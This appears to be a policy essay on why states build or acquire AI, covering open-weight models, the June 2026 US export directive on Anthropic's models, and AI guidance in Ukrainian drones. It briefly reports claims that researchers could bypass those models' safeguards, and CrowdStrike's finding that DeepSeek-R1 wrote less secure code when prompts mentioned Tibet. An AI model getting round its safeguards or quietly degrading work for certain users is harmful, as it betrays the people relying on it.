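India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, attributes India's programme to national interest, a wish for technological sovereignty and soft power. Pakistan entered the index only in 2026. According to IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026), a recent assessment found that its national AI policy lacks the resources to meet its targets. Hindustan Times' *Cash-strapped Pakistan’s jet, missile display exposes reliance on China, Turkey* (2026) reports that Pakistan's forces buy their drones from China and Turkey. Both outlets are Indian and have little reason to portray Pakistan favourably. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September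 2025 that the use of autonomous munitions in that year's conflict with India "manifests the dangers which AI can pose", according to the United Nations' account of the meeting. In another statement that year, Pakistan accused India of using autonomous loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. These complaints concern weapons India used and do not explain anything Pakistan is building. At the September debate, the Indian diplomat Sibi George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, presented AI as a force for economic growth and social progress. The two countries meet the condition of hostility, and Pakistan watches India's autonomous weapons closely, but none of this shows that either country is training models because of the other.

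South Korea's largest model near the top of the CNAS list is A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights. SK Telecom trained it in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, which would cost around $5 million to rent at $2 per chip per hour. By a common rule of thumb, the training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/250 of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The developers published the weights under a licence that lets anybody use and modify them. They say they want to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models, and the government wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers. The officials who, MLex reported, compared AI to nuclear weapons as a deterrent came closer to describing a race. But a race would also require North Korea to react, and Pyongyang is so secretive that SIPRI cannot give a figure for its military spending. North Korea's motives cannot be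 established, so there is no good basis for saying that the two Koreas are racing to build models.

Neither Israel's nor Iran's motive for acquiring AI can be established. Israel's armed forces have combined Microsoft's cloud with their own targeting systems, but that does not show why they acquired the technology. Iran is under an American arms embargo that restricts its access to advanced chips, so it would have a strong reason to build its own AI even if Israel had no AI. An Iranian model would therefore be poor evidence of a race without some record of why Iran built it. Iran has reacted to other countries' AI with a threat against AI infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates, made during the war that began in February 2026, according to *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026). A state might threaten to destroy data centres if it could not match them, and this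 threat was aimed at a third country.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates compete for investment and influence, but they fall outside the definition of regional rivals because they do not plan for war with each other as India and Pakistan do. Their AI programmes do look like a contest for prestige. Counterpoint ranks the Emirati model Falcon H1 first among the world's sovereign models and puts Saudi Arabia's ALLaM in the leading group, ahead of models from India, South Korea and France. The ranking gives credit for government ownership and use in public services, so it does not show that either model is close to the frontier. The Arabic version of Falcon H1 has at most 34 billion weights, and ALLaM started from Llama. The UAE's 2017 strategy forecast that AI would add about $91 billion to the economy. In 2019 the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said that whoever led the AI race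 would lead the future, but he did not mention Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials' reasons are not clear enough to say whether Saudi Arabia is reacting to the UAE.

### What Washington asked of Abu Dhabi

The best evidence of an outside state changing a regional power's AI programme comes from American pressure on the UAE. In 2023 the White House was worried about Chinese ties at G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the country's AI plans. According to Ray and colleagues, whose research Google supported, American officials pressed the UAE to distance itself from certain partners. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, then said that the company could not work with both sides. G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres in exchange for continued access to advanced American chips.

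The separation from China was incomplete. Lunate, a separate holding company with the same chairman as G42, took over G42's China investment fund, and other large Emirati companies still work with both American and Chinese partners. In July 2024 the chairs of two US House committees warned that technology from G42's partnership with Microsoft could still reach the Chinese Communist Party without stronger protections. Chavez points out that in September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Washington could insist that G42 remove Huawei's hardware from the data centre because it controlled the American chips that Abu Dhabi wanted in return, but it had not stopped G42 from downloading a Chinese model.

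Abu Dhabi's government cloud shows the same dependence. The $3.54 billion project runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data-centre system that Oracle operates. It keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, which addresses one worry about foreign suppliers, but American companies still provide the chips and run the cloud. CNAS finds this pattern almost everywhere. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS argues that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one part of the American supply chain to another.

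### India facing China

China, India's other rival, is much stronger. India's Sarvam 105B is about one twenty-seventh the size of China's Kimi K3, and CSET finds that India depends far more than China does on American chips and cloud services. In 2010, Loo thought it an overstretch to say that the two countries openly regarded each other as enemies, and suggested that India might simply be spending its new wealth on overdue modernisation. His doubt about their hostility has been harder to sustain since Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on the border in 2020.

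His doubt about reaction still applies to AI. China's developers measure themselves against American ones and would almost certainly release the same models if India had none. Wallace required racing states to have roughly comparable strength, which India and China do not have in frontier models. At most, India is trying to catch up with a country that is not reacting to it. Huntington distinguished states that balance an enemy by increasing their own strength from states that do it through allies, and thought arms races arose when states increased their own strength. India may be relying on allies instead. If it feared Chinese AI above all, it could reasonably buy more American AI, which would be faster than training its own but would leave it more dependent. Indian officials speak of sovereignty, which is at least as much a reason to avoid relying on American suppliers as to guard against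 Chinese soldiers, so their public reasons do not show how much fear of China contributed to Sarvam.

### Russia's GigaChat

Russia does train large models. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 702 billion weights, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3 and nearly seven times as many as Sarvam 105B. The state-controlled bank Sber developed it and trained it on its own Christofari supercomputer. Middle East AI News describes Russia as the UAE's closest counterpart in controlling the whole process from hardware to model. GigaChat shows that Russia is trying to compete, but the number of weights gives little idea of how good the model is, and Russia was still missing from Späth's list of leaders in 2026.

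GigaChat's purpose is much less clear. Western governments restricted advanced chip sales to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Moscow has already lost a supplier and has reason to avoid depending on foreign ones. The Russian government also has reasons to want a Russian-language model under domestic control, because it controls its media, and to compete with American AI, because it regards the United States as its main opponent. Any of these three motives would produce a large domestic model on domestically owned hardware, so the motive can't be inferred from GigaChat's existence. Competition with Ukrainian models is the least likely explanation, because Ukraine has no frontier developer to match. The Ukrainian project that CNAS highlights from the first half of 2026 is a platform for defence data.

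### Fear of the supplier or fear of the rival

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced in July 2026 that the government would train its existing sovereign models on security data to produce a cybersecurity model by the end of the year. The plan came weeks after the American export restrictions of June, and *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) presents it as a response to the risk of relying on foreign technology. In his quoted remarks, Bae instead warned that attackers can use AI to find and exploit software weaknesses, and that South Korea must prepare its defences.

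Both readings can be true. The threat of attack explains why Seoul wants such a model, and the American restrictions help to explain why it wants its own within months. North Korea is an obvious source of cyberattacks on the South, but Bae described what AI lets any attacker do and did not point to a North Korean model that Seoul had to match. The announcement is therefore little evidence of a race between the Koreas, though it is good evidence that a supplier's restrictions can speed up a national programme.

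Elsewhere, officials and developers mention suppliers much more often than a rival's models. The developers of A.X K1 want to depend less on foreign companies, and the IndiaAI Mission refers to "tech sovereignty". *Pakistan Urges Measures to Keep AI Out of Global Arms Race* (Gilani, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI must not become concentrated in a few countries or companies, and that regulation must not be used to deny developing countries technology. *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (Geo News, 2026) adds that he backed a Chinese-led plan for cooperation on AI, which would suit a country looking for a second supplier. Even Pakistan's naval chief, Admiral Naveed Ashraf, gave a general reason for taking AI seriously, closer to Buzan's technological imperative than to a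 reply to India. He said in November that advances in AI and information technology are reshaping modern warfare, according to *AI, Information Technology Reshaping Modern Warfare* (Gilani, 2026).

Public statements are biased, because a minister speaking at the United Nations or to foreign investors will prefer to talk about development and sovereignty, and a general planning for war may say nothing. CNAS believes that more countries are training models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign providers, but this is an interpretation, and it fits the think tank's advice that Washington should become a more reliable partner. The number of models trained from scratch was already doubling every year before June 2026, so the withdrawal of the American models cannot have started the trend. Worry about suppliers could still have started it, since export controls began before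 the withdrawal, but so could national pride or falling costs.

Governments' actions are more informative. In CNAS's data, most home-built models are small and most governments publish the weights. A state that feared its neighbour's AI above all would instead want the strongest system it could get, rent one if that was fastest, and keep its own work secret. The data fit much better with fear of suppliers, which would lead a state to accept a weaker model in return for control and not to mind much who else used it. However, language policy and industrial policy would produce much the same pattern, so the data are stronger evidence against a race between neighbours than for fear of suppliers as the main cause.

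The case for a race is stronger for AI used in weapons. Pakistan described a particular Indian capability as a danger, and no official quoted here has said as much about a rival's language model. Showing that the two countries are racing in autonomous munitions would still require evidence that Pakistan bought or built more of them because India used them, and that India then did the same in response.

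## Getting AI without training it: open weights, rented models and purchased weapons

A state that fears losing its AI supplier needs to know how much the supplier could take back, which depends on whether the state downloaded the AI, rented it or bought it as part of a weapon.

### From a download to a closed network

A defence ministry can download Kimi K3 and pay only for the machines to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, the company published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Within a day it had also taken first place from Fable 5 on a popular ranking for front-end coding, the writing of web pages and app screens, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks,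 so the results probably overstate Kimi K3's abilities, but it is clearly a capable model.

The first step is the download itself. The size of the file follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits per weight. Developers usually train with more bits per weight, and rounding the weights to four bits shrinks the file but loses some accuracy. The file takes about three hours to download on a one-gigabit line and fits on a portable drive that an officer can carry into a building with no internet connection.

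Running the model takes far more hardware than storing it, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone fill 18 chips. Servers normally hold eight chips, so one working copy needs three servers, or 24 chips, which leaves about 500 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them costs roughly $420,000 a year. Each copy can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a general staff with thousands of users would need hundreds of chips.

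A model with 8 billion weights, stored at four bits each, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory. A good laptop or a small computer in a vehicle can run it.

Most of the largest models use only part of their weights for any one word. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo at about a trillion weights, with 55 billion active. That cuts the arithmetic by about 95 per cent but saves no memory, since the next word may need different weights. A lack of memory therefore keeps poorer users from running the biggest models. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match what the best models could do a year or less earlier. A brigade with a gaming computer is perhaps a year behind the best closed models, while a ministry with three servers is a few months behind.

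Iran can download the weights of Kimi K3 as easily as Israel can. But Iran is under embargo, so to run it, Iran would have to smuggle in American chips or find others, or else settle for a smaller model.

The next step is to adapt the model. Many offices will not need to change the weights, because software can search the ministry's documents and paste the relevant pages into each question. Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, helps with things that are hard to look up, such as military slang or the format of an intelligence report. The standard method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight it adjusts, counting the weight itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. An 8-billion-weight model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, or two H100s, while Kimi K3 needs about 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s.

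Low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021, needs much less memory than retraining every weight. A model stores its weights in large tables, and one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes that table, trains two thin ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and then adds their product to the original. The two thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, 0.8 per cent as many as the original. The chips still have to hold the frozen model, but they need almost no memory for corrections and averages.

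Good military data is harder to get than the method for fine-tuning a model on it. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, had been training an Arabic language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations and had gathered about 100 billion words. Few armies have a comparable dataset in usable form. A model fine-tuned on secret material can repeat passages from it, so the ministry has to guard the adapted weights as closely as the intercepts.

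On a closed network, the ministry's staff then do all the work a supplier would otherwise do, including testing the model, patching the software that serves it, deciding who may ask it which questions, and noticing when its answers are wrong. Lawfare compares China's open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese firms once sold abroad, a cheap entry point that is useless without the surrounding technology. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power over its telecoms network.

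The comparison only partly holds for a model on a closed network. A ministry that has the servers can replace Kimi K3 with Amazon's Ergo in days, although it has to repeat the fine-tuning. Replacing the chips, or the people who know how to run them, would take much longer.

### How old a downloaded model is

Published estimates put open models about three to seven months behind closed ones. The British government's AI institute looked only at cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla measured the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR.

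| Source | Date | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Semafor (British institute) | August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Spatial reasoning from photographs | about 7 months |
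| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best American open model | 177 days |

The gap is wider for cyber skills and for reasoning about photographs than for general capability, and an army would care about both. The American row matters to a buyer that won't run a Chinese model on a classified network.

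Epoch puts open models four months behind closed ones, a gap of eight points on its capability index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By Mozilla's measure, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. Either kind can handle work that would take a person less than eight hours.

A ministry's own delays may matter more than any of this. If testing and security approval take a year, officers will be using a model fifteen or sixteen months old. A rival that approves the same model in three months can use it nine months earlier, without training or buying anything better.

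### Papers, tenders and systems in use

Most public evidence about open models in armies comes from research papers, which show that somebody tried a model, and tenders, which show that somebody wanted to buy one. Soldiers may never use these models. Most of the evidence concerns China.

ChatBIT, the best-known research model, is a question-answering tool for military use built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, built it and described it in a June 2024 paper. They fine-tuned Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny fraction of its original training data. When Reuters reported on the paper that November, it was still unclear whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Meta's licence banned military use, but in practice the ban could not stop anyone who already had the file. Days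 after the Reuters report, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

More recent procurement records point to Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies sought DeepSeek, and one for Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a vehicle that the company said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at up to 50 kilometres an hour, though a manufacturer's display is weak evidence of which vehicles Chinese units use.

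The clearest case of actual use is in a hospital, not in combat. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that the general hospital of the army's Central Theatre Command had installed a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The hospital kept patient data on its own servers, which open weights make possible.

The public record is even thinner for the regional rivals. SK Telecom's agreement with South Korea's defence ministry and Naver's offer of a small model for closed networks are plans and products, and both use Korean-built models. There is no equally good public evidence of an Indian, Pakistani or Iranian unit relying on a downloaded general-purpose model in operations. That absence proves little, because a unit that downloads a model and runs it offline signs no contract and appears on no customer list. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt,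 Nong and colleagues (2025) expect the worldwide spread of Chinese open models to change who relies on whom. They urge policymakers to study how people use these models, though hardly anyone outside an army can study how it uses them.

The claim that open weights already supply much of regional forces' AI is therefore plausible but undocumented.

### Eighteen days in June

A ministry that rents a model gets access to it through an account and a contract. The ministry supplies its own data, a network connection and staff to check the answers, and it can use the best model on public sale without buying servers. The developer, the company that hosts the model, or a government with authority over either can end that access.

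The American government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. On 2 June an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers over the release of frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a single company needs a licence for particular exports, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

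According to press accounts that the law firm cites, another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the government had given it no details of the security concern, according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* in Pakistan's The Express Tribune. By 13 June the company had shut off both models for all customers, including American ones, and a US official had confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order at the time, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so foreign customers had no published criteria to meet.

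On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, so Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic said the organisations that regained access were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, the Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people.

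Withdrawing the letter ended the episode after eighteen days and restored access, but it didn't settle whether the government could do the same again. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. The letter treated it as one. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't have it yet. One of the two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner in every country. An American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

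For a regional power, the most worrying part is that the order of 12 June treated officers from friendly countries, such as Israel and South Korea, the same as Iranian officers.

Competitors quickly took advantage of the directive. Lawfare reports that the Chinese firm Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Lawfare describes all three as responses to the directive, but that can be true only of the timing and advertising, because training a large model takes much longer than a day or two.

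### Israel and Microsoft

Israel has fought a war using AI rented from American companies. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been in the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. A war suddenly requires more computing capacity than any ministry keeps idle in peacetime, and a cloud company can supply it within days.

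Microsoft could also withdraw its services. In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

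The damage to Israel was probably modest, because it had warning, a copy of its data and another seller available. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August report and planned to take them to Amazon. Losing the service in the middle of an offensive would have been harder to manage. So would a cutoff ordered by the US government, because the obvious alternatives to Microsoft are also American.

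A ministry can reduce this risk by renting an open-weight model instead of a closed one. Several companies can host the same model, so a ministry that loses one host can switch to another, or run the model itself if it has the chips.

### What the seller of a weapon keeps

The buyer of an AI-equipped drone or missile can store, test and fire it without asking anyone. The buyer also supplies the crews, maintenance and intelligence about where to send it. The usefulness of a small target-recognition network depends far more on how well it copes with what the enemy is doing now than on how many months it lags behind frontier AI. Keeping it up to date depends on the seller, who usually keeps the source code, training images and retraining tools.

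An army might buy a drone whose manufacturer trained its software to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled images. If the other side welds cages over its turrets or changes its camouflage, recognition may get worse. The army can photograph the new shapes, but without the training tools it has to send the pictures to the manufacturer and wait. Even without a secret off-switch in the weapon, the manufacturer can be slow, charge heavily, or decline because its government disapproves of the war. It also learns from the pictures what its customer is fighting.

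Spare parts work the same way but more slowly, since a fleet that can't get replacement engines or batteries shrinks month by month. End-use terms also give the supplier legal control, because the buyer promises not to transfer the weapon, to allow inspections, and sometimes not to use it in certain ways.

Pakistan's American F-16 fighters are a well-documented example, though an old one with little AI in it. In 1990 Washington blocked delivery of F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for, because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. Deliveries resumed in the 2000s on stricter terms. In July 2019 the Pentagon told Congress of a $125 million plan to keep 60 contractors in Pakistan to help oversee the aircraft and monitor their use around the clock. A month later a senior State Department official complained in a letter to Pakistan's air chief that the air force had moved F-16s and American missiles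 to bases that the sales agreement did not cover. U.S. News & World Report published the letter's contents that December. In December 2025 Washington proposed a $686 million package of upgrades and support to keep the jets flying until 2040.

The letter came six months after Pakistan and India fought in the air, and American rules had not grounded Pakistan's aircraft that day. A seller's control works mostly between wars. It determines what condition the fleet will be in when the next war starts, and whether the buyer can replace its losses if the fighting continues. With software, that control may take effect sooner, because an opponent can change its jamming or camouflage within weeks, while an airframe lasts for decades.

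### Whether open weights are a safe hedge

A ministry that saved a copy of Kimi K3 in 2026 will still have it in 2036. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that once a developer has published a model, export rules can help only at particular chokepoints.

The ministry will also inherit the model's flaws. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, wrote code with security holes in 19 per cent of ordinary tests, but in 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of the model's political training than sabotage. An Indian officer would want to know what else the model might do when a prompt mentions Ladakh, which is hard to tell from the published weights.

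The larger problem is supply, because this hedge works only if developers keep releasing the weights of new models, and they can stop for commercial reasons alone. Meta's Llama is the most common starting point for national models, yet Epoch AI's data lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through a paid interface. Alibaba has also kept some of its larger Qwen models behind a paid interface. Other firms have moved toward open release. Amazon, for example, published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

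Washington has considered restrictions too. In July 2026 reports circulated that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology firms signed a letter supporting open weights, and Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that his company, Anthropic, had never advocated such a ban. Mozilla reports that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could even implement one. The reported ban would not have bound an Indian or Korean ministry directly, but it would have applied to the American contractors and cloud companies they hire. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* raised the risk that regulating the commercial market could unintentionally affect defence users.

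Beijing matters more because the best open models are Chinese. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS notes that the options included barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech at a Shanghai conference, but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think a compromise is forming in which firms would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

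On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve national defence. Foreign armies were not relying on these technologies. The restricted category matters more, because Chinese export law normally requires a licence to export technology in it. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the rules would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

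The draft also exempts access through paid interfaces, websites and apps. Beijing would thus leave rented AI unrestricted and take more control over the AI that foreigners can keep, which is the kind a buyer worried about being cut off would prefer.

CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing has made clear it can cut off open releases but isn't doing so. This second reading fits China's interests better for now. Cheung and Wang explain that open releases help to offset China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a common model to design for. Those reasons would weaken if Chinese firms caught up, or if one of their models proved dangerous enough to frighten Beijing.

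Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate of how far saved copies of open models would fall behind if nobody published new ones. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months. If that pace held, closed models would go from handling tasks 1.7 times as long as the saved copies can to about eight times as long within a year. A saved copy would still translate intercepts as well as before, but would fall furthest behind on long, complicated jobs. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects states to respond by combining assured access to foreign models with modified open ones and home-built ones that they can fall back on. Besides the saved model file, a fallback needs its own chips and staff who have practised running it.

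Licensing would change the balance between neighbours in a way that a general stop to exports would not. India and Pakistan can both download Kimi K3, but if China required an export licence for a future model, it could grant one for Pakistan and refuse one for India.

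## How much battlefield value comes without a frontier model

Control over supply matters only if the AI changes what happens in a battle. To say that regional armies get most of AI's battlefield value from purchased and open systems, one would need three results for the same job: N with no AI, A with the AI that such an army can obtain today, and F with the best model in existence. The share available without a frontier model is then

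(A − N) / (F − N)

Suppose a brigade hits 15 targets in 100 attempts without AI, 60 with a cheap guidance module and 70 with the best system anyone could build. The cheap module provides 45 of the 55 extra hits possible with the best system, or 82 per cent. The remaining 10 hits are the frontier premium, F − A.

No army has published F for any job, though Ukraine offers rough values of N and A for one. Hits per drone, hours of analysts' work and missiles shot down have no common unit, so the claim has to be tested one job at a time.

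| Function | What usually does the work | Frontier model involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition and terminal guidance | A small image network or tracker on a chip in the weapon | No |
| Sorting of intelligence | Image and speech recognition, with language models for text | Sometimes |
| Planning and logistics | Mapping, ballistics and forecasting software, and large language models in American use | Yes, in the United States |
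| Air defence | Radar software, sound classifiers, trackers on interceptors | No |

The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) distinguishes armies' partnerships with developers of general-purpose models from their deals with suppliers of task-specific AI. It documents military AI activity in all 73 countries it covers, but contracts and programmes are not evidence of results.

### The last few hundred metres

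The best numbers are for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through goggles showing the drone's camera picture. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Drone operators told her that small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent on most missions. The picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, hills block the radio signal, and portable Russian jammers cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect.

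Machine-vision guidance takes over for that last stretch. The pilot finds a truck and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. In the version made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another steers the drone, and a small neural network redraws the truck's outline as it moves. Once locked on, the drone needs no link to the pilot. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the company's TFL-1 module works over the final 400 to 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone reaches the jammer. The module consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs $50 to $100.

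The hit rates below come from CSIS and from UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

| Conditions | Hit rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most pilots, manual control | 10–15% | Ukrainian drone operators |
| Highly skilled pilots, manual control | 30–50% | Ukrainian drone operators |
| Autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and manufacturers |
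| TFL-1, first 10 test launches | 100% | Early trials |
| TFL-1, first 20 combat uses | about 50% | Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade |

For an ordinary pilot, going from 15 to 75 per cent is a fivefold gain. For a highly skilled pilot, the gain is 1.5 to 2.5 times. CSIS estimates three to four times. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning*, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which sells the module, claims two to four times for 10 per cent more money.

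None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. Units may save the modules for certain targets or give them to their better crews, and "success" has no agreed meaning. Soldiers expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. Only the Nemesis figure in the table comes from a named unit's combat use. It is based on ten hits in twenty attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

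The module is still worth buying under much more pessimistic assumptions. If a drone costs $1,000 and the module adds $100, each hit costs about $6,700 in drones at a 15 per cent hit rate without the module, and $2,200 with the module at the Nemesis rate. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 to 16.5 per cent. But a skilled pilot who hits 40 per cent of the time without the module spends $2,500 per hit, which is close to the cost with it. Much of the AI's contribution is to substitute for training. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in between half an hour and a day, which would matter a great deal to an army of conscripts.

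### How much of the drone war is AI

*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. The figure measures the effect of drones, most of which have had little or no AI. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The share has probably grown since. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) describes a TFL-1 drone that Ukraine cleared for large-scale procurement in April 2026.

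Unmanned ground vehicles are similar. They completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". When Ukraine attacked without infantry near Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered every robot by remote control.

Fibre-optic drones are a low-tech alternative to AI guidance. They trail a thin cable back to the pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Machine-vision guidance should therefore be compared with fibre-optic drones as well as with jammed radio-controlled ones, but there are no published figures for the comparison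 with fibre. AI's advantage over fibre is probably in range and payload, because the cable is heavy.

Other weapons have become more accurate for reasons unrelated to AI. Russian guided bombs were much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit a satellite-related upgrade, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

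### Cheap homing and expensive promises

Russia has come to use the same kind of AI. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Moscow is not competing for frontier AI, despite Sber's GigaChat, and that its strategy is to adapt open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military work. The AI in Russia's drones is far simpler than these models.

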